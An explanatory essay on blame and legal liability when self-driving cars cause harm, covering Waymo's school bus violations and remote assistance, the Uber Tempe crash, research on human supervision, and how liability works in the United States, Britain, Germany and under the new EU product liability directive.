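Waymo explained the problem in its December 2025 recall report, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove off to clear the way. In terms of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, a rule about courtesy ranked above a rule that protects children. The fix gave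 priority to staying stopped. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the assistant in Michigan answered "No".

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a recall had worked. Most of the school bus violations came after the fix was in place, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

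A query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before it completed the fix, while the year after the fix contained roughly 36 weeks of school. So the weekly rate could have fallen by three quarters and most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. If all the incidents happened by the end of March, the rate fell by no more than about half. Either way, some cars kept passing buses after Waymo had installed the fix.

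### The assistant, the question and the car

The assistant's contribution in Austin is the easiest to identify. The bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out, so "No" was wrong. But it matters a great deal whether the assistant had a clear view of the bus or a small, blurred image, and whether they had ten seconds to look or felt they had two. The preliminary account doesn't settle either point.

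The wording of the question may have contributed too. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" can mean that it is some other kind of vehicle, that the signals are off, or perhaps only that the assistant can't see them. The assistant also can't tell from the question what the car will do with the answer. Someone asked "May the car pass this bus?" might look more carefully. This explanation is a guess based on the wording, and investigators haven't endorsed it. Five weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistance played around school buses, what criteria allowed a car to proceed, and how the company changed the assistants' interface.

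The driving policy did well at first, because the car stopped when four human drivers did not, and it requested help. The car then moved because of an assistant's one-word answer. Waymo says the automated driving system can reject an assistant's advice, so the company can't treat the answer as a command the car had to obey.

A small calculation shows why a single answer shouldn't have been enough. Suppose the car's sensors make it 90% likely that the signals are on, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

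(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

One chance in six of driving illegally past children is far too high, especially when the car could wait for the bus to leave. The car had no passenger to delay, and the drivers behind it also had to wait by law. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that contradicts the sensors. If each assistant were wrong 2% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 2,500 questions. But two people looking at the same blurred image would make related errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

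It is unclear whether the defect described in the recall contributed to the January incident. Waymo had already installed the fix, and the recall report doesn't mention remote assistance. A second problem may have produced the same result.

### How well people watch a machine

Psychologists knew long before self-driving cars that people are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and signalled whenever it made a double jump. After half an hour, they missed more of the jumps.

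Driver assistance creates a similar task. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for about a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. They generally responded within seconds. But a driver can silence a warning by moving the steering wheel slightly, so a quick response doesn't prove that the driver was paying attention.

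Taking back control also takes longer than most people would guess. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). When asked to take over on a motorway, drivers who had been doing nothing else needed about 2 to 26 seconds, and those who had been reading needed 3 to 21. These takeovers weren't urgent, so many drivers presumably took their time, and people react faster in an emergency. But the range is still a problem for any designer who plans around the average, because a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

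A company can calculate how a driver's inattention affects risk. Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, and its driver must be looking at the road at that moment to correct it. If the driver looks away for a total of 5 seconds an hour, the driver will miss a mistake once every 720,000 hours on average. If the driver looks away for a third of the time, that will happen once every 3,000 hours, which is 240 times as often with the same car.

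The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have known that some of its drivers would look away, though not which ones or when. Similarly, any company can predict that some of 10,000 answers from remote assistants will be wrong, but not which ones.

Supervision can still help. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. The NTSB considered both changes improvements. Two people can share the work, and drivers who know they are being monitored on camera are less likely to watch television.

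### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied how people divide blame. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could overrule the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

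Tempe fits the second pattern, because the ADS failed to slow down and Vasquez failed to make up for it. The study suggests that the public, and perhaps a jury, would put less blame on the machine, and therefore on the company that built it. This is why Awad, Levine and colleagues worry about leaving safety standards for such cars to juries.

How people judge the Austin case depends on how much they know about it. Someone who learns only that the car stopped and a human assistant told it to go will blame the assistant. If they also learn that the car had sensors pointed at the stop arms and was free to ignore the answer, they have two mistakes to consider, the assistant's and the car's. Even then, they will be too lenient with the car if they respond as people did in the study.

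The participants judged short, invented stories, and details in real cases could change their minds. The study also measured people's opinions, which may not be fair. To judge what is fair, we need an account of when someone deserves blame.

### A gap in responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, even if we would usually blame somebody for that kind of harm. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after training.

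Waymo's August 2025 release comes fairly close to what Matthias had in mind. As far as the recall report shows, nobody decided that cars should drive past school buses. The behaviour emerged when engineers changed how the ADS made predictions, and the change interacted badly with an older feature. If Waymo had tested the release as well as anyone could reasonably expect, it might be unfair to blame anyone for the first car that passed a bus.

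But that excuse weakens quickly. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case in September, and its engineers found the cause in October. From then on, the company knew what its cars might do and could choose whether to keep them on the road while it tested and installed a fix. By January it also knew that the fix hadn't ended the violations, because it had received at least four more since November, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

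The responsibility gap was even smaller in Tempe. Uber was running a test programme because it expected the ADS to fail, though perhaps no engineer could have predicted that it would mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB found that Uber hadn't adequately managed risks it had anticipated. People can be responsible for releasing a machine whose behaviour they know they can't predict, if they take too few precautions. So the gap that Matthias describes is real but fairly narrow. It covers only failures that remain after reasonable precautions, and only until someone learns of them.

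### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can play a similar part in an automated system. When the system fails, the nearest person gets the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

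Tempe is partly an example of this. Vasquez, who was in the driving seat, was convicted, while the company that had designed her job so badly was not charged. But Elish's idea is strongest when the operator could have done very little, and Vasquez could have done what mattered most, which was to watch the road. It would be wrong to treat her simply as a scapegoat. A fairer criticism of the outcome is that only she was prosecuted.

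Two people who each neglect a duty can both be fully to blame for the same death, so neither Uber nor Vasquez is less to blame because the other also failed. Compensation is different. Payments to a victim have to add up to some total, so the civil liability of supervisors raises the problem of how to divide them.

The assistant in Michigan could become a moral crumple zone more easily than Vasquez, because "No" is a clear, quotable mistake and it is hard to see from outside how readily the policy acts on it. There is little sign of this so far. The NTSB didn't name the assistant, and NHTSA is investigating Waymo's software.

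### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out two conditions for human control, neither of which requires a person to have a hand on the wheel.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. A car tracks the reason for stopping at a school bus if it waits while children may be crossing and drives on when they are safe. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

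Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Someone crossing the road is a reason to slow down, regardless of what she is pushing, but the car didn't slow down for her while its classification of her kept changing. Even once it had recognised the danger, its design prevented it from braking hard to reduce her injuries. The tracing condition is closer to being met. The NTSB ruled out any lack of experience or knowledge of the ADS on Vasquez's part as a factor in the crash, and taking over was her job. The condition is less well met among Uber's management, because the board found that the company's self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management.

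In Austin the car tracked the right reason until it received the assistant's answer. The assistant was looking at the bus but may not have known how the car would use a "No", while Waymo's engineers knew how the car would use it but weren't looking at the bus. So no one may have had all the understanding that the tracing condition requires. Waymo could fix this by telling assistants what the car will do after each answer, for example by labelling the "No" button "Car will pass the bus".

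The theory is less helpful in deciding how much blame each person deserves. It requires at least one suitable person in the chain. A company could try to meet this requirement by training its most junior employee and having them sign a form, but the person who answers for a decision should also have the power to change it.

### Working conditions and rules

Waymo reports about 70 assistants for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. About half of those on duty are in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Waymo trains the overseas staff in American road law. Senator Markey called the arrangement unacceptable, and Tesla, a competitor, told California's regulators that its own American staff know the local rules better and have better network connections.

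These concerns are reasonable, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin bus was in Michigan. Workload may matter more than location. On an ordinary day, if each of 3,000 cars asked one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, 25 assistants would be busy at any moment, and 70 would be plenty. If a third of the cars asked for help at once, the 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to answer them all, and they would be working with the knowledge that hundreds of cars were waiting.

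Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo later said that the surge in requests had overwhelmed its assistance system.

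Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla Manager Says Full Self-Driving Cars Were 'Rolling Hazards'*, reports on a lawsuit in which a former employee alleges that Tesla overextended the safety operators who watch its own taxis. The allegation is unproven. If it proves true, it will be relevant to any crash that Tesla blames on an operator's lapse of attention, because overworking operators makes such lapses more likely.

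California brought in new rules on 28 April 2026. They distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time. Companies must train their assistants and identify them to the state. Both drivers and assistants must hold a valid driving licence, which can be foreign, and be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop. Since July, companies have also had to answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

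The rules are weaker on fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary self-driving cars have no such limit. Yet California makes taxi drivers take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day, and driving through a screen seems unlikely to be less tiring than driving a taxi.

Penalties are also uneven. When a driverless car breaks the law in California, a police officer who sees it can now issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but the notice carries no specified penalty. A human driver would get a fine and could eventually lose their licence. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests that states give companies something like penalty points, so that repeated dangerous violations would force them to suspend operations.

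### What a supervisor needs before blame is fair

It is unfair to blame someone for failing to do something they couldn't have done or had no way of knowing they should do. So it is fair to blame a person who supervises a car only if they had enough time, information, authority and training.

The time a supervisor is given to respond has to include the seconds it takes to notice and understand a problem. If a car hands over control 1.2 seconds before an impact, a driver who fails to prevent the crash has done nothing wrong in that time. Vasquez is to blame for the five seconds before that, when she could have been watching. The Austin assistant was helping a car that had already stopped, so conditions on the road set no deadline, but a queue of other requests might have.

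Supervisors also need to see what matters and to know what the car will do next. A test driver can see the road but often can't tell whether the ADS has recognised a pedestrian. A display showing that the car could not consistently classify what was ahead would have helped an attentive driver in Vasquez's position, but not one who was looking at a phone. A remote assistant depends entirely on what the company puts on the screen. Blaming the assistant in Michigan would be premature until investigators establish what the screen showed.

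Authority means being able to choose the safe option without suffering for it. Vasquez could have braked at any time. An assistant who can answer only "Yes" or "No" lacks the authority to say that the picture is unclear, and one whose employer counts answers per hour may be allowed to say so but suffer for it. California's requirement that assistants be able to immobilise a car helps, but only if the assistant realises something is wrong before the car has passed the bus.

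Training should include practice with failures that supervisors rarely see on ordinary shifts. In one afternoon, a simulator could show a test driver 20 pedestrians whom the car fails to recognise. Owners who supervise driver assistance usually get far less preparation. American regulators hold a Tesla owner fully responsible for the car's driving, and the owner has the authority to brake. But an owner who was never taught how attention fades deserves less moral blame for a lapse than a professional who is paid to watch, even if the law treats the two alike.

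By these standards Vasquez deserved some blame, and a conviction for endangerment doesn't seem excessive. The same standards apply to managers, who supervise the car less directly but usually under much better conditions. The people at Uber who removed the second driver had months to think about it, could watch video of drivers at work, and could have reversed the decision. They lacked expertise in safety management, but the company could have hired people who had it.

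Waymo's clearest decision of this kind came in November 2025, when the Austin school district asked it to stop operating while school buses were running and it refused, according to CBS News. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo's cars handle school buses better than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's buses. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people.

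Whether Waymo's cars handle stopped buses worse than human drivers do depends on how often they meet them. If Waymo's cars made up one in 1,000 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, and committed violations at the same rate as human drivers, they would commit about 10 a year. They had committed at least two dozen by late January, so in that case they would be clearly worse. If they made up one in 100, they would be expected to commit about 100 a year, and Waymo would be right that its cars do better. Waymo knows how often its cars meet stopped buses and could publish the figure.

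A reader of Koopman's post defended the cars on the grounds that they reduce risk overall. That is a good argument against banning them, but the school district had asked only for a pause at certain hours. Koopman also mentions less drastic options, such as putting a safety driver in each car or using online bus trackers to avoid the buses. Waymo's managers had weeks to consider these options, far better data than the district, and full authority over the fleet. They can therefore fairly be asked to justify the refusal, whatever investigators conclude about the assistant's answer.

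## Who is liable today when a self-driving car does harm?

Waymo's managers may owe the public an explanation for running cars around school buses. Who must pay for injuries is a separate legal question, and the rules differ considerably between countries.

Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a crosswalk because a parked van hides part of it. The car sends a remote assistant a query about whether the crosswalk is clear, and the assistant answers "Yes". The car's software accepts the answer, and the car pulls away and breaks the leg of a woman walking out from behind the van. Her treatment and lost wages cost 200,000 dollars, pounds or euros. One company trained the driving policy, runs the taxi and employs the assistant.

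### The United States

In most states nobody has to pay the woman until the company accepts liability or a court imposes it. If she has health insurance, her insurer will usually pay the hospital in the meantime. Her lawyer makes a claim against the company, and the company's liability insurer normally negotiates a settlement.

The amount of insurance available to pay the claim depends on the state. Smith (2026) reports in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, written for Connecticut's legislature, that 38 states have insurance rules for autonomous vehicles, and 19 of them require no more coverage than for an ordinary car. California requires at least $5 million. Arizona's minimum for one injured person is $25,000, an eighth of the woman's loss. A large company could pay the rest itself, but a small operator might not be able to.

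If the case goes to court, negligence is probably the easiest claim for her to bring. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and broke it, and that she suffered a loss as a result. An employer is generally liable for employees' careless mistakes at work, so she can sue over the assistant's answer without proving anything about a neural network. If the assistant's screen clearly showed her, the case may be simple. If the assistant worked for a contractor, the company could try to pass the claim on to the contractor.

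Her case would be harder if the car had pulled away without asking anyone. She would need evidence that the company had designed, tested or released the software carelessly, or that the car was a defective product. Asche (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, expects American courts to rely mainly on existing product law while there is no federal liability standard. A lawyer quoted in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* objects that victims might then have to prove a design flaw after an ordinary collision.

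Product liability is often strict, but the woman still has to prove a defect. Florida, for example, uses two tests. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The woman could argue under the first test that people expect a taxi to wait until it can see that a crosswalk is clear. Under the second, she could propose a design that makes the car creep forward at walking pace until it can see past the van, whatever the assistant answers.

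Companies also try to settle liability in their contracts. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* reports that Waymo accepts liability for how its system drives. Tesla's manual makes the owner responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, and its purchase agreement sends disputes to private arbitration. Mercedes has used similar terms for its level 3 system. These clauses matter to customers, but they don't bind pedestrians, who never signed the contracts.

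### California's notices and the stalled federal bill

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), a notice identifies the alleged violation, the car's license plate, and the date, time and place. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The California State Assembly notes that police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department relies on companies to report their own alleged offences.

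A notice carries no fine, but the department gained other powers in April 2026. It can now cut the number of cars a company runs, limit where or when they drive, or require a person on board. Before then it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did.

A notice would help the injured woman only a little, and she would get no money from it. An officer has to see the violation, and in her case the police would probably arrive afterwards. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it.

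Congress has not passed a liability law for self-driving cars. The main proposal, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would require each manufacturer to develop a safety case, as the new UN rules do. States could no longer ban the sale of a car whose manufacturer had one, or demand their own crash reports. They would keep control of traffic law, vehicle registration, inspections and insurance. Under the bill, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", meaning law developed by judges, such as negligence. The woman could therefore sue as she can now. She might also try to obtain the safety case, which would have to explain how the car responds to pedestrians.

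The SELF DRIVE Act has made little progress. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11, according to the National Law Review. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full committee had reached no agreement by June. The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to a large highway bill, but Land Line expects Congress to extend the current highway law and leave the new one to the Congress that convenes in January 2027 (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*). The SELF DRIVE Act would then lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

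### Benavides v. Tesla

The leading American case on how a supervising driver and a developer share fault arose from a crash on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

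Both sides agreed that McGee had driven badly. The dispute was about whether Tesla's design had also helped to cause the crash. The plaintiffs, Benavides' estate and Angulo, argued that Tesla had given inadequate warnings and that Autopilot had three design defects:

- Drivers could switch it on anywhere. Tesla's instructions warned against using it on roads like this one, which had two lanes and a stop sign, but the car let McGee do so.
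- It did too little to keep drivers attentive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that very trip.
- It did not brake automatically for a vehicle parked outside its lane.

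In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida juries must judge a design by the technology available when the company made the product. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had admitted there would have been no crash if he had paid attention.

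McGee's use of the accelerator is a good defense against the complaint about braking, since a driver who presses it is telling the car to go. It is a weaker defense against the complaint about strikeouts, because by the day of the crash the car had recorded 23 signs that he did not watch the road, and locking him out of Autopilot for longer would have required no new sensor. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. That is plausible but hard to prove, because McGee could also have dropped the phone while driving without Autopilot.

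On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million and McGee's share was about $86 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and Tesla alone has to pay those. McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. If that settlement was less than McGee's share, the victims can't collect the difference from Tesla.

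The victims' status as bystanders mattered because, according to Marquette Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla in most states.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside because, in her view, the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect the missing features, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and get hit from behind. In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough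 evidence that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026).

Even if the court agrees that Tesla is liable, it may reduce the award. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution sets an even lower cap.

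Benavides will settle little about driverless taxis, whatever the appeals court decides. Two of the three alleged defects concerned how Autopilot managed its human supervisor, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. The jury also assigned two thirds of the fault to a reckless driver. In the crosswalk case, the same company would pay both shares however a jury divided the fault between the assistant and the software.

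The division would matter again if the developer had trained the policy and a separate operator employed the assistant. The developer could then blame the assistant's answer, and the operator could blame the car for accepting it. In a state with Florida's rule, the woman would have to collect each company's share separately. Benavides shows that a jury may hold a developer partly liable even when a person made the more obvious mistake. But one jury's verdict doesn't bind another, and a ruling on appeal would concern Florida law.

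U.S. Congress' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), a bill two senators introduced in August 2026, could block some claims of this kind. It would bar common-law liability for failing to build a vehicle that exceeds the federal safety standards.

### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

British law makes the woman's position much simpler, at least in principle. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The woman has to prove that this happened and what she lost, but not that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. If she was careless herself, perhaps by stepping out without looking, a court can reduce the payment.

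The insurer is still liable when the assistant makes a mistake. The Act covers accidents that an automated vehicle only partly causes, and a person who answers a question isn't controlling the car. It would be different if a remote driver were steering, because the car would no longer be driving itself.

After paying the woman, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever else was legally responsible. It could sue the operator for the assistant's negligence, or the manufacturer for a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The hard argument about software still takes place, but it is between companies that can afford experts, and she doesn't have to wait for the result.

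The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds duties for companies. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the car's driving safe and lawful. A taxi with no one able to take over also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. Regulators will be able to fine these companies or suspend their authorisation or licence. A company may commit a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information that matters to safety.

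Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person inside who is in a position to take over. While the car drives itself, that person will have immunity from offences such as speeding or careless driving that arise from how it drives. They will still have to respond if the car signals them to take control, and will remain responsible for matters like insurance. The immunity covers criminal offences, so it doesn't affect the woman's claim. It also wouldn't apply in her case, because a driverless taxi has no user-in-charge.

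Some of these rules are not usable yet. The insurance rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as automated. The 2024 Act replaces the original list of these vehicles with a system of authorisation, which depends on the safety principles that were still in draft in summer 2026. The government aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. If the taxi were a trial vehicle without official recognition, the woman would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, backed by compulsory motor insurance.

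### Germany: the keeper pays without fault

The woman can claim compensation under an existing principle of German law. The Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries that arise from its operation. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle for their own purposes and at their own expense, here the taxi company. She has to prove that the taxi injured her and how much she lost. The company can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside that no reasonable care could have prevented. Neither faulty software nor a wrong answer from the company's own assistant qualifies.

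She can claim directly from the company's insurer, so in practice the insurer pays first, as in Britain. The keeper's strict liability for injuries caused by a car operating autonomously is limited to €10 million per accident, twice the usual amount. Her own carelessness can reduce her claim, though normally not if she is under ten, because German law does not hold children that young responsible for accidents with motor vehicles.

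The 2021 law on autonomous driving also created a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre using data from the car, switch the system off when the car signals that this is necessary, and contact passengers if the car has brought itself to a safe stop. German law presumes that a human driver is at fault after a crash, but the supervisor is liable only if the woman proves that the supervisor was careless. She has little reason to try, since she can claim from the keeper without proving that anyone was careless. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

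German law also requires the car to check a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and to stop safely instead of carrying it out if it would endanger anyone. So if the woman was within view of the taxi's sensors, the supervisor's mistake would not fully explain the crash. Her lawyer, or an insurer seeking to recover its money, could ask why the car carried out the manoeuvre.

### The new European rules on defective products

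In the European Union, national traffic law and compulsory motor insurance still determine who pays the woman first. The new Product Liability Directive governs only her claim against the companies that made the car or its software, or an insurer's attempt to recover money from them. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Most cars already on the road therefore remain under the old directive of 1985, which does not mention software.

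The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. A company that sells a driving policy to a car maker can be liable, alongside the car maker, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The directive also covers "related services", digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One example in its preamble is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. It is unclear whether a remote assistant's answer counts as part of such a service. If it does, the wrong "Yes" might itself make the taxi defective.

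Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it can send updates itself or through someone else. Suppose a company sells the taxi in 2027, discovers in 2028 that its policy relies too readily on assistants near parked vans, and still hasn't fixed this when the taxi hits the woman in 2029. The company can't defend itself by showing that the policy met the standards of 2027.

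Manufacturers may still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. But the relevant period also includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. The defence would therefore have been of little use to a developer in Waymo's position in Austin once its engineers had found out why its cars were passing school buses.

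The directive similarly requires a court to consider how any ability to keep learning affects a product's safety. Its preamble adds that manufacturers who design products that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. An operator that retrains the policy without the original developer's involvement may become liable as a manufacturer if the change is substantial.

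Courts will probably have to decide how the directive applies to a car sold in 2025 that receives a new driving policy in 2027. The car was sold too early for the new rules to apply, but the software might count as a product placed on the market in 2027.

The woman still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives her several kinds of help:

- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
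- The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.
- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it. The preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty.

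The company can rebut each presumption. National courts could also easily disagree about what "likely" means. A collision with a pedestrian is not necessarily an obvious malfunction, because a good driver might have hit her too. It would be much closer to one if the car pulled away with an unobstructed view of someone directly ahead.

The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the victim by blaming somebody else's mistake. If these rules had governed Benavides and the court had found that a defect in the car helped cause the crash, the plaintiffs could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla. Tesla would then have had to seek a contribution from McGee.

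### Proving a defect in a learned policy

An engineer investigating a faulty brake can often find a cracked part and compare it with a sound one, but a learned driving policy has no such part because its behaviour comes from the whole network. Even with a very good policy, a car will sometimes hit someone, and the network may be working exactly as its developer trained it when that happens.

A lawyer therefore usually has to compare the policy with something else, such as a careful driver, the company's own safety criteria, or another design. An outsider would find it difficult to test another design, because only the developer has the data and computers to retrain the policy. The new version may also cause different accidents. Suppose it prevents eight injuries to pedestrians per 100 million miles, but brakes needlessly more often and causes five injuries in rear-end collisions. The woman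 can argue that it reduces injuries by three overall. The company may answer that it couldn't reasonably have known this before release, or that the two kinds of injury aren't comparable.

Logs can narrow the dispute considerably. A useful record would include the video from the car, the objects it had detected, the software version, the question, the picture the assistant saw, the answer, and the car's next commands. Different records would point to different mistakes:

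- If the car had detected the woman and moved anyway, the fault probably lies in the driving policy or in how the car weighs advice.
- If she is plainly visible in the video but missing from the list of objects, the car failed to detect her.
- If the car could not have seen her but the assistant's screen showed her, the assistant or the design of the screen is the likelier problem.
- If she was hidden from both, somebody designed a system that lets a car act on a "Yes" from a person who can't see the crosswalk.

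The last defect may be the easiest to prove, because a rule about when to accept advice is probably ordinary code or a written procedure that a judge can read.

With the recording and the software, an expert can also replay the scene. Suppose the expert runs it 1,000 times with each version of the software, moving the van and the woman slightly each time, and the car hits her in 120 runs with the version from the crash but only five with the next. This is good evidence that the earlier version had a weakness the company could correct, though it doesn't show which part of the training caused it. But American federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to prove a defect with a fix made after the injury. Under the EU directive, a better later version isn't enough to prove a defect, but a court must take any safety recall into account. In either place, the woman would have a stronger case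 if company emails showed that engineers knew of the weakness before the crash.

All these methods require access to evidence that the company holds. In Benavides, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of mishandling data from the crash, while Tesla maintains in its motion that the judge had rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Public reports can't replace this evidence, because companies can redact them. By mid-March 2026 Tesla had reported 15 crashes involving its taxis to federal regulators, and Changing Lanes found that Tesla had redacted the description of every one.

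American plaintiffs can demand documents and question engineers under oath before a trial, but this is expensive and may not be worth it for $200,000. After a notice of noncompliance, California's Department of Motor Vehicles can ask a company for video and for the car's speed, braking and steering commands, which helps the regulator more directly than the woman. Germany requires the keeper to store specified data after an accident, including the software version and any commands sent to the car from outside, and lets an injured person request what they need for a claim. The EU directive's disclosure rule could make the biggest difference in countries like Germany, whose courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do.

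### Who bears what

The table shows how the woman's claim would work in each system in December 2026.

| | United States | Great Britain | Germany | EU product directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Often her own health insurer; the company's insurer pays after a settlement or judgment | The taxi's insurer | The keeper's insurer | National traffic law decides |
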